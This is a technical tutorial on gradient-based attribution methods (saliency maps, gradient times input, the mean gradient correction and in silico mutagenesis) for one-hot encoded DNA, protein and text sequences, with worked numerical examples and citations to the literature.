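# Gradient-based attribution for one-hot encoded sequences: saliency maps and gradient times input

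## Sequences as numbers and the gradient of a model's score

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for estimating which parts of an input matter to a neural network's output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with weights set by training, so we can use calculus to work out how fast its output for a given input would rise or fall as each input number changed. The methods turn these rates of change into an attribution map, which is a set of scores for the pixels of an image, the letters of a DNA sequence or the words of a sentence. They need little computation and work on almost any network, and researchers have applied them to text and DNA since the mid-2010s. However, they assume that the input can change by a small amount, which is true of images but not of sequences.

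### One-hot tables and embeddings

A network takes numbers, so a sequence needs a numerical form. Numbering the letters of DNA (A = 1, C = 2, G = 3, T = 4) would build in a false order, with C somehow lying between A and G. The usual choice is one-hot encoding: a table with one row per position and one column per possible character, holding 1 for the character present and 0 elsewhere. For the DNA string GATA the table is:

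| Position | Character | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proteins need 20 columns, one for each amino acid. Ordinary text works the same way with a wider table. Here is the string "bad" in the 26 lower-case letters, with the columns from e to z run together because they hold only zeros:

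| Position | Character | a | b | c | d | e–z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and their tables are far wider. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) uses a vocabulary of 29,493 words, so a twenty-word sentence would become a table of nearly 590,000 entries, twenty of which are 1. The model represents each word by an embedding, a short vector of learned numbers (ten in this paper). In practice, programs look up the embedding by the word's place in the vocabulary, without building the table.

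Looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot row by a matrix $W$ that holds all the embeddings, one per row. The multiplication scales the chosen embedding by 1 and all the others by 0, then adds them up, which leaves only the chosen embedding. For example, if the letters a and b had the embeddings (0.5, −1) and (2, 0), the one-hot row for b would return (2, 0). Gradient methods on text depend on this equivalence. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts for language models, explains that a multiplication has a derivative, while a look-up does not.

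### The target score and its derivatives

We write $X$ for the one-hot table and $X_{l,a}$ for its entry at position $l$ and character $a$. With the model's weights fixed, $X$ determines a target score $f(X)$, which is a single number. The score might be a logit (a model's raw score for a class or token before it becomes a probability), the log-probability of the next word, or how strongly a protein is predicted to bind the DNA. Most networks have many outputs, so we have to choose one number to explain before computing a map.

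The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to one entry is the change in the score per unit change in that entry while all the other entries stay put. Suppose the score for GATA is 3.000, and raising the entry for A in the second row from 1 to 1.01 lifts it to 3.020. The derivative there is about 0.020 / 0.01 = 2. Every entry has such a number, the zeros included, and together they form a table of the same shape as $X$, the input gradient:

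$$G_{l,a} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{l,a}}$$

Why should this measure importance? In a linear model the case is clear. If the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries, the derivative at each entry is simply its weight, the same for every input, and the weights are all there is to know about the model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began from this case and carried it over to deep image classifiers with a first-order Taylor expansion. Close to a particular input $X_0$, even a highly non-linear function is roughly linear:

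$$f(X) \approx f(X_0) + \sum_{l,a} G_{l,a}\,(X_{l,a} - X_{0,l,a})$$

The gradient at $X_0$ acts as the weights for that input and others close to it. How close they must be depends on the network, and this matters a lot for sequences.

Backpropagation finds the derivatives of the score with respect to all the input entries in one backward pass. The program runs the network forward once to get the score, then works back to the input layer by layer, applying the chain rule and reusing intermediate results. A DNA sequence of 200 letters has 800 entries, so finding the derivatives by changing each entry slightly and rerunning the network would take 800 extra runs. Training uses the same routine to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the program computes derivatives with respect to the input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) notes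 that most deep-learning software can do this with a single call. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attribution maps, gives how little computation it takes as one of two reasons for using a gradient method.

In a language model the backward pass reaches the embeddings before it reaches the one-hot table, and training has no need to go further. Denil and colleagues took the extra step. If $\delta_l$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position $l$, and $w_a$ is the embedding of word $a$, the chain rule gives a dot product:

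$$G_{l,a} = \delta_l \cdot w_a$$

With the toy embeddings above and $\delta_l$ = (3, 1), the derivative is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 for b and 3 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5 for a. The same calculation gives a derivative for any word in the vocabulary at any position, whether or not the word occurs in the sentence.

### Characters change only in whole steps

The derivative is exact for infinitesimal changes, but such changes to a one-hot encoded sequence only produce inputs that never occur. In GATA, the second row is (1, 0, 0, 0), which represents A. Changing it slightly, to (1.01, 0, 0, 0) or (0.99, 0, 0.01, 0), gives a row that doesn't represent any base. The smallest valid change at that position takes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1 in a single step. Images are different, because a photograph with one pixel brightened by one per cent is still a realistic photograph.

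The early papers barely address this. Simonyan and colleagues suggested that a large derivative marks a pixel that needs to change least to move the score most. Denil and colleagues applied the same interpretation to words, and *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) applied it to nucleotides, the letters of DNA. But it is hard to see what changing a nucleotide "least" could mean.

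Part of this problem also affects images. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that people usually want to know what would happen if a feature were removed or substantially changed. The gradient predicts this accurately only if the model is close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training doesn't push a model to be close to linear over that range, and a user may have no way to tell whether it is. The team works at Guide Labs, which builds models with attribution designed into their training and so has a stake in after-the-fact methods being weak, but the mathematical point holds regardless. For a pixel, the gradient becomes accurate once the change is small enough, but a character can only be swapped for another whole character, so the change can't be made smaller.

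Some geometry helps to keep track of what the derivative refers to. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, treat each row of a DNA table as four numbers that are never negative and obey

$$x + y + z + w = 1$$

The set of all such rows is the simplex, which is a triangle for an alphabet of three characters and a tetrahedron for DNA. The tetrahedron's four corners are the four one-hot rows. Points between the corners have a meaning in biology. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) can represent a site where 70 per cent of a collection of sequences have an A. But a network trained on one-hot sequences receives only corners during training.

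Replacing A with G moves the input along an edge of the tetrahedron. The model has a definite score at both ends, but the slope at the start may be a poor guide to the total change. Raising the entry for A to 1.01 and leaving the rest alone instead moves the input off the simplex, because the row no longer sums to 1. Majdandzic and colleagues argue that a network can behave arbitrarily off the simplex, since no data constrain it there and tests on real sequences would not reveal the difference.

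For example, suppose we add 100 × (x + y + z + w − 1), computed on the second row, to any network's score. The added term is zero for every real sequence, so the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. But all four gradient entries in that row increase by 100, and only the differences between them stay the same.

### From photographs to text and DNA

A saliency map is an attribution map made from the size of the input gradient at each position. The name comes from work on photographs. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes, then took the magnitude of the derivative of a class score at each pixel. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. The maps could be used to locate objects, even though the network was trained without object locations. Boxes drawn from them had a 46.4 per cent error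 rate in a 2013 localisation contest, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner.

Denil and colleagues applied the technique to text a year later, ranking the sentences of film reviews by their gradients and extracting the top ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, differentiated with respect to the embeddings rather than the one-hot input, which gives 60 values for each word instead of one. In their heat maps for "I hate the movie", all three networks they tried had high saliency at "hate".

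In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) multiplied the gradient by the input, entry by entry, for DNA sequences. They described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, although a row of zeros does not represent any base. In a one-hot table, the multiplication sets every entry to zero except the one for the character present, so gradient times input is just the gradient at that character. Shrikumar and colleagues included the method mainly for comparison with their own, DeepLIFT, which found a DNA pattern that gradient times input missed. Lanchantin and colleagues did the same multiplication that year, but took absolute values and called the result a saliency map. Because the names in the literature overlap, readers may need to check what a given paper computed.

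Biologists use the scores mainly to find motifs, which are short recurring DNA patterns such as the site where a particular transcription factor (a protein that regulates genes) binds. Lanchantin and colleagues took the nine-letter stretch with the highest total saliency in each sequence as a candidate motif. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes the fuller procedure now in use, in which software clusters high-scoring stretches from many maps into motif-like patterns.

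Researchers also use attribution scores to rank genetic variants. A person's genome differs from the reference at many single letters, and estimating how each difference changes a predicted activity helps researchers pick the few worth studying for a link to disease. This requires more from the gradient than finding motifs does, because it depends on the effect of a specific substitution at a specific position. With text, people usually want to see which words drove a prediction.

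### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map that highlights "hate" in "I hate the movie" looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would call this plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model did. An explanation can have either without the other, and they think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst possible outcome.

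They also hold that nobody can judge a map's faithfulness by inspecting it, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. Nor do they accept better performance by users as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

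The same confusion can arise in respectable experiments. Denil and colleagues tested their extracts by keeping only the top fifth of each review's sentences and passing them to a classifier, which got 82.84 per cent right, against 83.04 per cent on full reviews and 73.20 per cent on random sentences. But the classifier was a separate, much simpler model (naïve Bayes), so the results show that the chosen sentences carry the reviewer's opinion. They are at most indirect evidence that the original network relied on those sentences. Similarly, a biologist who sees a known motif highlighted knows that the motif is in the sequence, but still has to check whether the network used it.

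Li and colleagues found a case where the check failed. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the saliency of their simplest network fell entirely on the second clause, but the network classified the sentence as very negative. Running the network on the second clause alone exposed the problem. It confidently returned a positive label, so the first clause must have caused the negative classification. They concluded that first derivatives are perhaps too rough an approximation for highly non-linear cases.

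Madsen and colleagues build that kind of check into their definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. They think gradient methods fail the first condition. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly visible, so researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any map to be wrong somewhere, because it approximates the model and so loses information. They would replace the pass-or-fail verdict with a measure of how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or on a particular group of inputs.

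## Computing a saliency map and a gradient-times-input map

Saliency maps and gradient-times-input maps both come from the input gradient. The procedure has five steps, and the two maps differ only in the fourth:

1. Choose the target score.
2. Feed the sequence to the network as a one-hot table, and have the software track derivatives with respect to that table.
3. Run the network forward to get the score, then backward to get the input gradient.
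4. Reduce the gradient at each position to one number.
5. Draw the numbers along the sequence.

For example, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Deep Sequence Model for Genome Wide Discovery*, trained a small network to tell protein-coding DNA from DNA between genes, using sequences of 200 letters. For each sequence, they differentiated the logit of the labelled class with respect to the embeddings (128 numbers per letter) rather than the one-hot table, then summed the absolute values of the gradient at each position. The averages over 1,000 sequences were highest at positions 20–40 and 160–190.

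### Logit or probability

If a model predicts a quantity such as binding strength, the prediction itself can serve as the target score. A classifier offers a choice of logit, probability or log-probability. With two classes, many networks have a single logit $z$ and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial X_{l,a}} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial X_{l,a}}$$

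The factor *p*(1 − *p*) that multiplies the logit gradient is 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.25 at a probability of 0.5. It scales every entry in a sequence's map equally, so the ranking within the map stays the same, but it distorts comparisons and averages across sequences. If two sequences had identical logit gradients and these two probabilities, the map for the more confidently classified sequence would be about 25 times fainter. At a logit of 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so a program that computes the factor from the rounded value returns a map of zeros. The log-probability has nearly the same problem, since its factor is 1 − *p*, or 0.01 at a probability of 0.99.

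Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer the logit for a similar reason. Simonyan and colleagues also used unnormalised class scores, but the reason they gave was about a different task, generating an image that typifies a class. In that task, an optimiser can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image more like a dog.

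With more than two classes, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out its derivative, which comes to

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

Here, using the probability rescales the logit gradient and also subtracts the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients, so anything that raises every logit equally drops out. The bracket on its own is the gradient of the log-probability, so for any one input the maps for probability and log-probability differ only in overall strength. This fits what Lerma and Lucas saw on photographs, where the two kinds of map rarely looked different. In their illustration, the maps did differ for a method that combines gradients from many inputs, where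 $p_c$ changes from one input to the next.

Using the logit rather than the probability as the target score can change the results considerably. In tests on images, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods varied significantly between the two, and that logits were better for locating the relevant region. It also notes that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between them. A published map is therefore hard to reproduce if the paper doesn't state the target score.

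### Adding the same function to every logit

The logit has a weakness of its own. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability as it was. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can vary with the input. Take any function $g(X)$ and add it to every logit:

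$$\tilde z_c(X) = z_c(X) + g(X), \qquad \nabla \tilde z_c = \nabla z_c + \nabla g$$

The new network gives every input the same probabilities as the old one, but its logit gradients have changed by $\nabla g$, which can be anything.

Suppose that $g$ is 50 times the entry for T at position 3. It raises all the logits by 50 for every sequence with a T there, and softmax cancels the increase. The gradient at that entry also rises by 50, so a map of any single logit would show that T as overwhelmingly important, even though the network's predictions depend on it no more than before. The mean correction, which subtracts the average over characters, would not remove this effect, because $g$ can change the gradient for one letter alone, whereas the off-simplex term in the previous section raised the gradient equally for all four letters at a position.

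Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could by chance produce such a pair of networks, with equal outputs but very different logit maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem by deliberately altering VGG19, a standard image classifier. After the alteration, heat maps computed from logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, regardless of class, while heat maps computed from probabilities stayed the same.

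Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet ordinary networks produce maps that look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits of a trained classifier also act as a rough model of what inputs of each class look like, and the gradients reflect that model. They trained image classifiers with an extra penalty that moved this implicit model closer to real data or further from it. They then deleted the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured how well accuracy held up. Maps from the classifiers whose implicit models were moved closer did best, and maps from the classifier whose implicit model was moved further away did worst. Gradients from the classifiers with closer implicit models also explained an ordinary classifier better than its own gradients did. This supports their view that a logit gradient can look good without describing how that network tells classes apart.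 They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where possible.

### The difference of two logits

Subtracting one logit from another removes the problem, because $g$ appears in both:

$$(z_t + g) - (z_f + g) = z_t - z_f = \log\frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities, so two networks with the same probabilities for all inputs have the same gradient for this target. The gradient also has no factor that shrinks as the network grows confident, so the difference keeps the main advantage of the logit. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi's network has two logits, and they differentiated only the one for the labelled class. Using the difference instead would have required no extra computation and would have protected their map from the shift.

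Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the same target for a different reason. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and its choice depends on both grammar and meaning. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 continues with "barking", and ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the last word, "from". That word explains the "-ing" ending but not why the verb is "barking". Yin and Neubig therefore ask why the model predicted one token instead of a chosen alternative, the foil, and differentiate the predicted token's score minus the foil's. The resulting map highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

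They tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". For each of 12 such patterns, they wrote a rule to pick out the words that determine which version is correct, in this case "teenagers". Contrastive maps from GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, matched the rules better overall than ordinary maps did, and ordinary maps did not always do better than random scores. However, the rules pick out the words a linguist would point to, so the test is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

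When a contrastive map uses gradient magnitudes, the result depends on whether the foil's gradient is subtracted from the target's before or after taking magnitudes. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) subtracts the gradients before taking the norm. If an entry has gradient 3 for the target and −3 for the foil, subtracting first gives 6, while taking absolute values first gives 0. Signed gradient times input gives the same result whether the subtraction comes before or after multiplying by the input.

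When there is no natural foil, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean score over all classes, which also cancels $g$. With two classes, this gives exactly half the difference of the logits. With 1,000 classes, it weights very unlikely classes the same as close rivals, whereas the log-probability weights each class by its current probability.

With any of these targets, the gradient can change even when the predictions for real sequences do not. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid sine wave to a model's loss barely changes the loss but can greatly change its gradient. With one-hot data, the predictions need not change at all. The function $\sin(2\pi x)$ is zero at both 0 and 1, the only values an entry can take, but its slope at both is about 6.28. Adding this function of a single entry to a single logit would change the map without changing any prediction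 for a real sequence. Ordinary training may never produce anything like this, but a contrastive target would not protect against it.

### Running the network

Programs that look up embeddings have to multiply by $W$ instead, which is equivalent. Any randomness used in training also has to be turned off. For instance, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi's network uses dropout, which disables a random 30 per cent of the units in one layer at each training step. If dropout were left on, each run would produce a different map for the same sequence.

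To process many sequences at once, a program can sum their target scores and run one backward pass on the total. Each sequence still gets its own gradient, because changing one sequence doesn't affect the scores of the others.

### Reducing each position to one number

The usual reductions at position $l$, where $a_l$ is the character present, are:

- maximum absolute gradient: $\max_a |G_{l,a}|$
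- L1 norm: $\sum_a |G_{l,a}|$
- L2 norm: $\sqrt{\sum_a G_{l,a}^2}$
- signed gradient times input: $\sum_a X_{l,a}\,G_{l,a} = G_{l,a_l}$
- absolute gradient times input: $|G_{l,a_l}|$

The first three give saliency maps. Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum over the colour channels of each pixel, though Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) mistakenly described those maps as using the L2 norm. Yin and Neubig used the L1 norm.

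Badger (2022), in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, uses the absolute value of gradient times input. He writes the rows of a data table (dates, amounts, shop names) as strings of characters and feeds them to a network in one-hot form. He explains that for images, the multiplication ranks a bright pixel above a dim one with the same gradient. For example, two pixels with gradient 0.5 and brightness 0.8 and 0.2 would score 0.4 and 0.1. He treats characters similarly, but in a one-hot table the multiplication only selects an entry without scaling it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that multiplied maps of photographs often look sharper, and that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph itself. One-hot entries are only 0 or 1, so they have no variation in brightness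 to add to the map.

Badger mentions that a missing character can be encoded either as a special character with its own column or as a row of zeros. Gradient times input always gives a row of zeros a score of zero, even if the gap strongly affects the prediction, but it can give a special character a nonzero score.

The following input gradient for the string GAT shows how much the reductions can disagree. Bold marks the entry for the letter present.

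| Position | Letter | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | 0.1 | −0.2 | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| 2 | A | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | T | −1.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | **0.2** |

| Reduction | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient times input | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Absolute gradient times input | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Maximum absolute gradient | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
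| L1 norm | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| L2 norm | 0.47 | 1.26 | 1.23 |

Position 3 ranks last under gradient times input but first under the maximum absolute gradient. Both norms rank position 2 first, partly because its four entries are all positive and the norms include the part those entries share. The signed and absolute versions of gradient times input agree here only because the three selected entries are positive.

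Papers disagree on whether to take absolute values of attributions. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison because absolute values hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that gradient methods on images depended on absolute values, and adopted them. For DNA and text, a signed map is usually more useful, since a biologist will want to know whether a letter raises or lowers the predicted binding.

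Shrikumar and colleagues draw DNA as a row of letters whose heights are the scores. Text is usually shown with its words coloured by score, for instance red for positive and blue for negative. Badger divides each map by its largest value, which turns the gradient-times-input scores for GAT into 0.44, 1 and 0.22. This makes the shapes of maps easy to compare but discards their magnitude, so even a sequence with nothing important in it will have a position that scores 1.

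Averaging maps over many sequences, as Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi did, makes sense only if a given position plays a similar role in every sequence. They also report nine positions above the 75th percentile of their averages. But about a quarter of the 200 positions, or 50, must lie above that percentile, so the nine must come from some other rule.

### What each map measures

Ancona and colleagues distinguish local attribution, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, from global attribution, which describes how much each input contributes compared with a baseline. They illustrate this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be

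$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so extra money should go into the second investment. Suppose the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. The contributions are then 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. Both conclusions are correct. A third investment with a multiplier of 20, in which the investor has put nothing, would have the largest derivative but contribute zero.

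The entry for A at position 3 of GAT has the steepest gradient in the table, −1.2, but its gradient times input is 0 because no A is present. The position's gradient-times-input score of 0.2 estimates how far the target score would fall if the entry for T went from 1 to 0. Its saliency score of 1.2 measures the target score's steepest response to any one letter's entry at that position. Together, the two scores would fit a protein that tolerates C, G or T there but not A.

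Gradient times input shows which of the characters present support the prediction. Saliency is better for finding positions where the choice of character matters, but it doesn't show which character produced the high score or whether that character raised or lowered the prediction, so the whole gradient table is worth keeping alongside the saliency map.

Gradient times input uses a table of zeros as its baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues used a different baseline in their 2017 DNA experiments, multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and a row of background letter frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3).

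### When the scores add up to the output

A linear model without a constant term has the output $f(X) = \sum_{l,a} w_{l,a} X_{l,a}$. Its gradient at each entry is the weight $w_{l,a}$, so

$$\sum_{l,a} X_{l,a}\,G_{l,a} = \sum_{l,a} X_{l,a}\,w_{l,a} = f(X)$$

The gradient-times-input scores add up to the output. If the GAT table came from such a model, the output would be 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.5, and each letter's score would be its share of that total. The saliency scores add up to 2.5, which doesn't correspond to anything in the model. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), if a model is smooth enough, any attribution method that meets three common requirements, including that the scores add up in this way, equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model.

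If the model adds a constant to every output, the scores no longer sum to the output. With a constant of 2, the output for GAT rises to 3.5, but the gradient and the scores stay the same, so the scores still total 1.5. The constant can instead be built into the weights. Each one-hot row contains exactly one 1, so adding 2 to all four weights at position 1 also raises every output by 2. The scores then become 2.4, 0.9 and 0.2, which total 3.5. Position 1 now looks by far the most important although the predictions are identical in both versions, so scores that add up correctly can still be badly distributed across positions.

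Deep networks contain many such constants, called biases, usually one for each unit. Many networks also use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that in a ReLU network with no biases the scores still add up exactly to the output, however deep the network is. Multiplying the input of such a network by any positive $k$ multiplies its output by $k$, so $f(kX) = k f(X)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives the sum above.

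With biases $b$, the input accounts for only part of the output:

$$f(X) = \sum_{l,a} X_{l,a}\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{l,a}} + \sum_i b_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}$$

A single ReLU unit can detect GATA by adding 1 for each correct letter and subtracting 3. For GATA it outputs 4 − 3 = 1. The gradient at each of the four letters is 1, so the gradient-times-input scores add up to 4. This is 3 more than the output because the scores leave out the bias of −3.

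Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's intermediate values using averages recorded during training, has the same effect as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Curved functions such as the sigmoid also leave a gap. At an input of 4, the sigmoid outputs 0.98 but its slope is about 0.018, so slope times input gives 0.07 and leaves 0.91 unexplained. Flat stretches like this also cause saturation, where a feature matters but its gradient is close to zero.

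Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no saliency map can, in general, both account for the whole output and depend only on the linear function that applies near the input. For example, a linear model of GAT has 12 weights and a constant, and 12 scores cannot represent all 13 numbers. They solve this by assigning scores to the biases too.

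## Estimating what a different character would do

Suppose a person's genome has a G where the reference genome has an A, and a biologist wants to know how replacing the A with a G changes a model's prediction. Running the network on the altered sequence gives the exact change, and the input gradient can estimate it for every possible substitution at once. Gradient times input does not estimate this change because it compares the A with a row of zeros, and a saliency map does not because it does not specify a letter. However, a small correction to gradient times input turns it into an average of the estimates for the possible substitutions.

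### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis (ISM) replaces each character by every alternative in turn and records the change in the model's output. It is the computer version of a laboratory experiment in which biologists make every single-letter mutant of a piece of DNA and measure each one. Write $X^{(l \to b)}$ for the one-hot table after character $b$ has replaced the character at position $l$. The ISM score is

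$$\mathrm{ISM}_{l,b} = f\big(X^{(l\to b)}\big) - f(X)$$

A negative score means that the substitution lowers the target score, and the character already present always scores 0. The scores form a table of the same shape as the one-hot table. This table has 4 × 60 entries for *CROTON*, a network that predicts the outcome of CRISPR gene editing from 60 letters of DNA. The CROTON team ran ISM only on sequences for which the prediction was within 0.05 of the true value, which avoids interpreting the network where it is wrong.

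In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) applied ISM to networks that tell protein-coding RNA from non-coding RNA. Their target score was the difference between the logits for the two classes. A sequence of $L$ letters has $3L$ single-letter variants, so a transcript of 1,200 letters, the longest they allowed, needs 3,600 extra runs of the network.

ISM runs the network only on one-hot sequences, which sit at the corners of the simplex, so the network's behavior elsewhere doesn't affect the scores. ISM is slow and has other weaknesses, but it gives the exact change in the model's output for a single substitution, so it can serve as the standard for judging a gradient estimate.

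### All the substitutions from one gradient

Replacing the character present, $a_l$, with another character $b$ changes two entries of the one-hot table. The entry for $a_l$ falls by 1 and the entry for $b$ rises by 1. The first-order Taylor expansion multiplies each change by the gradient at that entry and adds the results:

$$\mathrm{ISM}_{l,b} \approx G_{l,b} - G_{l,a_l}$$

The estimated effect of a substitution is the gradient for the new character minus the gradient for the old one. This assumes that the slope at the old character's corner of the simplex stays constant along the edge to the new character's corner. One forward pass and one backward pass produce the whole gradient table, which gives the estimates for all $3L$ substitutions. However, each backward pass computes gradients for only one target score, so explaining each output of a 100-output model separately would take 100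 backward passes per sequence, whereas each ISM run returns all 100 predictions together.

For the string GAT, with the input gradient tabulated in the previous section, the estimates are:

| Position | Letter present | Change to A | Change to C | Change to G | Change to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | −0.3 | −0.6 | – | −0.3 |
| 2 | A | – | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 3 | T | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | – |

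An A at position 3 would lower the score by 1.4, while C and G would make little or no difference. At position 2, G has a gradient of 0.6, but it would replace an A whose gradient is 0.9, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.3. Anyone who ranks genetic variants by the gradient at the new letter alone can therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the same estimate to fool text classifiers by changing a few characters. It differentiated the classifier's loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) with respect to the one-hot table. It then chose the character replacement, or flip, with the largest value of the gradient at the new character minus the gradient at the old one. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the Soweto township's birthday moved one classifier from "World", at 57 per cent, to "Sci/Tech", at 95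 per cent. *HotFlip* treated an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because every later character in the word shifts by one place, and added up their estimates.

HotFlip fooled a news classifier on more than 90 per cent of the test items, even when the classifier had to give the wrong label a confidence of 0.9. Random character changes did much worse. The estimates can therefore find damaging substitutions, but an attacker needs only a few of the largest estimates to be roughly right, and can check the classifier's actual output to see whether the attack has worked. Ebrahimi and colleagues also recomputed the gradient after each flip, because an estimate made for the original text may not hold once a character has changed.

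Samplers for discrete data use the estimate with a similar safeguard. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) describes an algorithm that draws random examples from a model by changing one entry at a time. It uses the gradient to propose each change, then corrects for errors in the estimate with a standard acceptance step (Metropolis-Hastings) that uses the model's real scores. An attribution map includes every estimate without such a correction, so users need to check some of them against real substitutions to find errors.

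### Subtracting the mean gradient

A table of substitutions has three numbers per position for DNA and 19 for a protein, and people who want to draw a sequence with its letters scaled by importance need one. Majdandzic and colleagues propose subtracting from each gradient entry the mean gradient over all characters at that position:

$$G^{\text{corr}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \mu_l, \qquad \mu_l = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a} G_{l,a}$$

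Here $A$ is the number of characters, 4 for DNA and 20 for proteins. In code, this mean correction takes a single line.

They derive it from the geometry of the simplex. The four entries of a DNA row always sum to 1, so the simplex lies in a flat three-dimensional slice of four-dimensional space. The direction perpendicular to the slice is $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, in which all four entries rise together. Any gradient splits into a part along the slice and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part is

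$$(G_l \cdot n)\,n = \mu_l\,(1,1,1,1)$$

Removing this part leaves the corrected gradient. At position 3 of GAT the row is (−1.2, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2), which sums to −0.8. The row's dot product with $n$ is −0.4, and multiplying by $n$ gives −0.2 in every column. Subtracting −0.2 from each entry leaves (−1.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which sums to zero.

The substitution estimates lead to the same formula without any geometry. Average the estimates at position $l$ over all $A$ characters, counting the character already present as a change of zero:

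$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_b \big(G_{l,b} - G_{l,a_l}\big) = \mu_l - G_{l,a_l} = -G^{\text{corr}}_{l,a_l}$$

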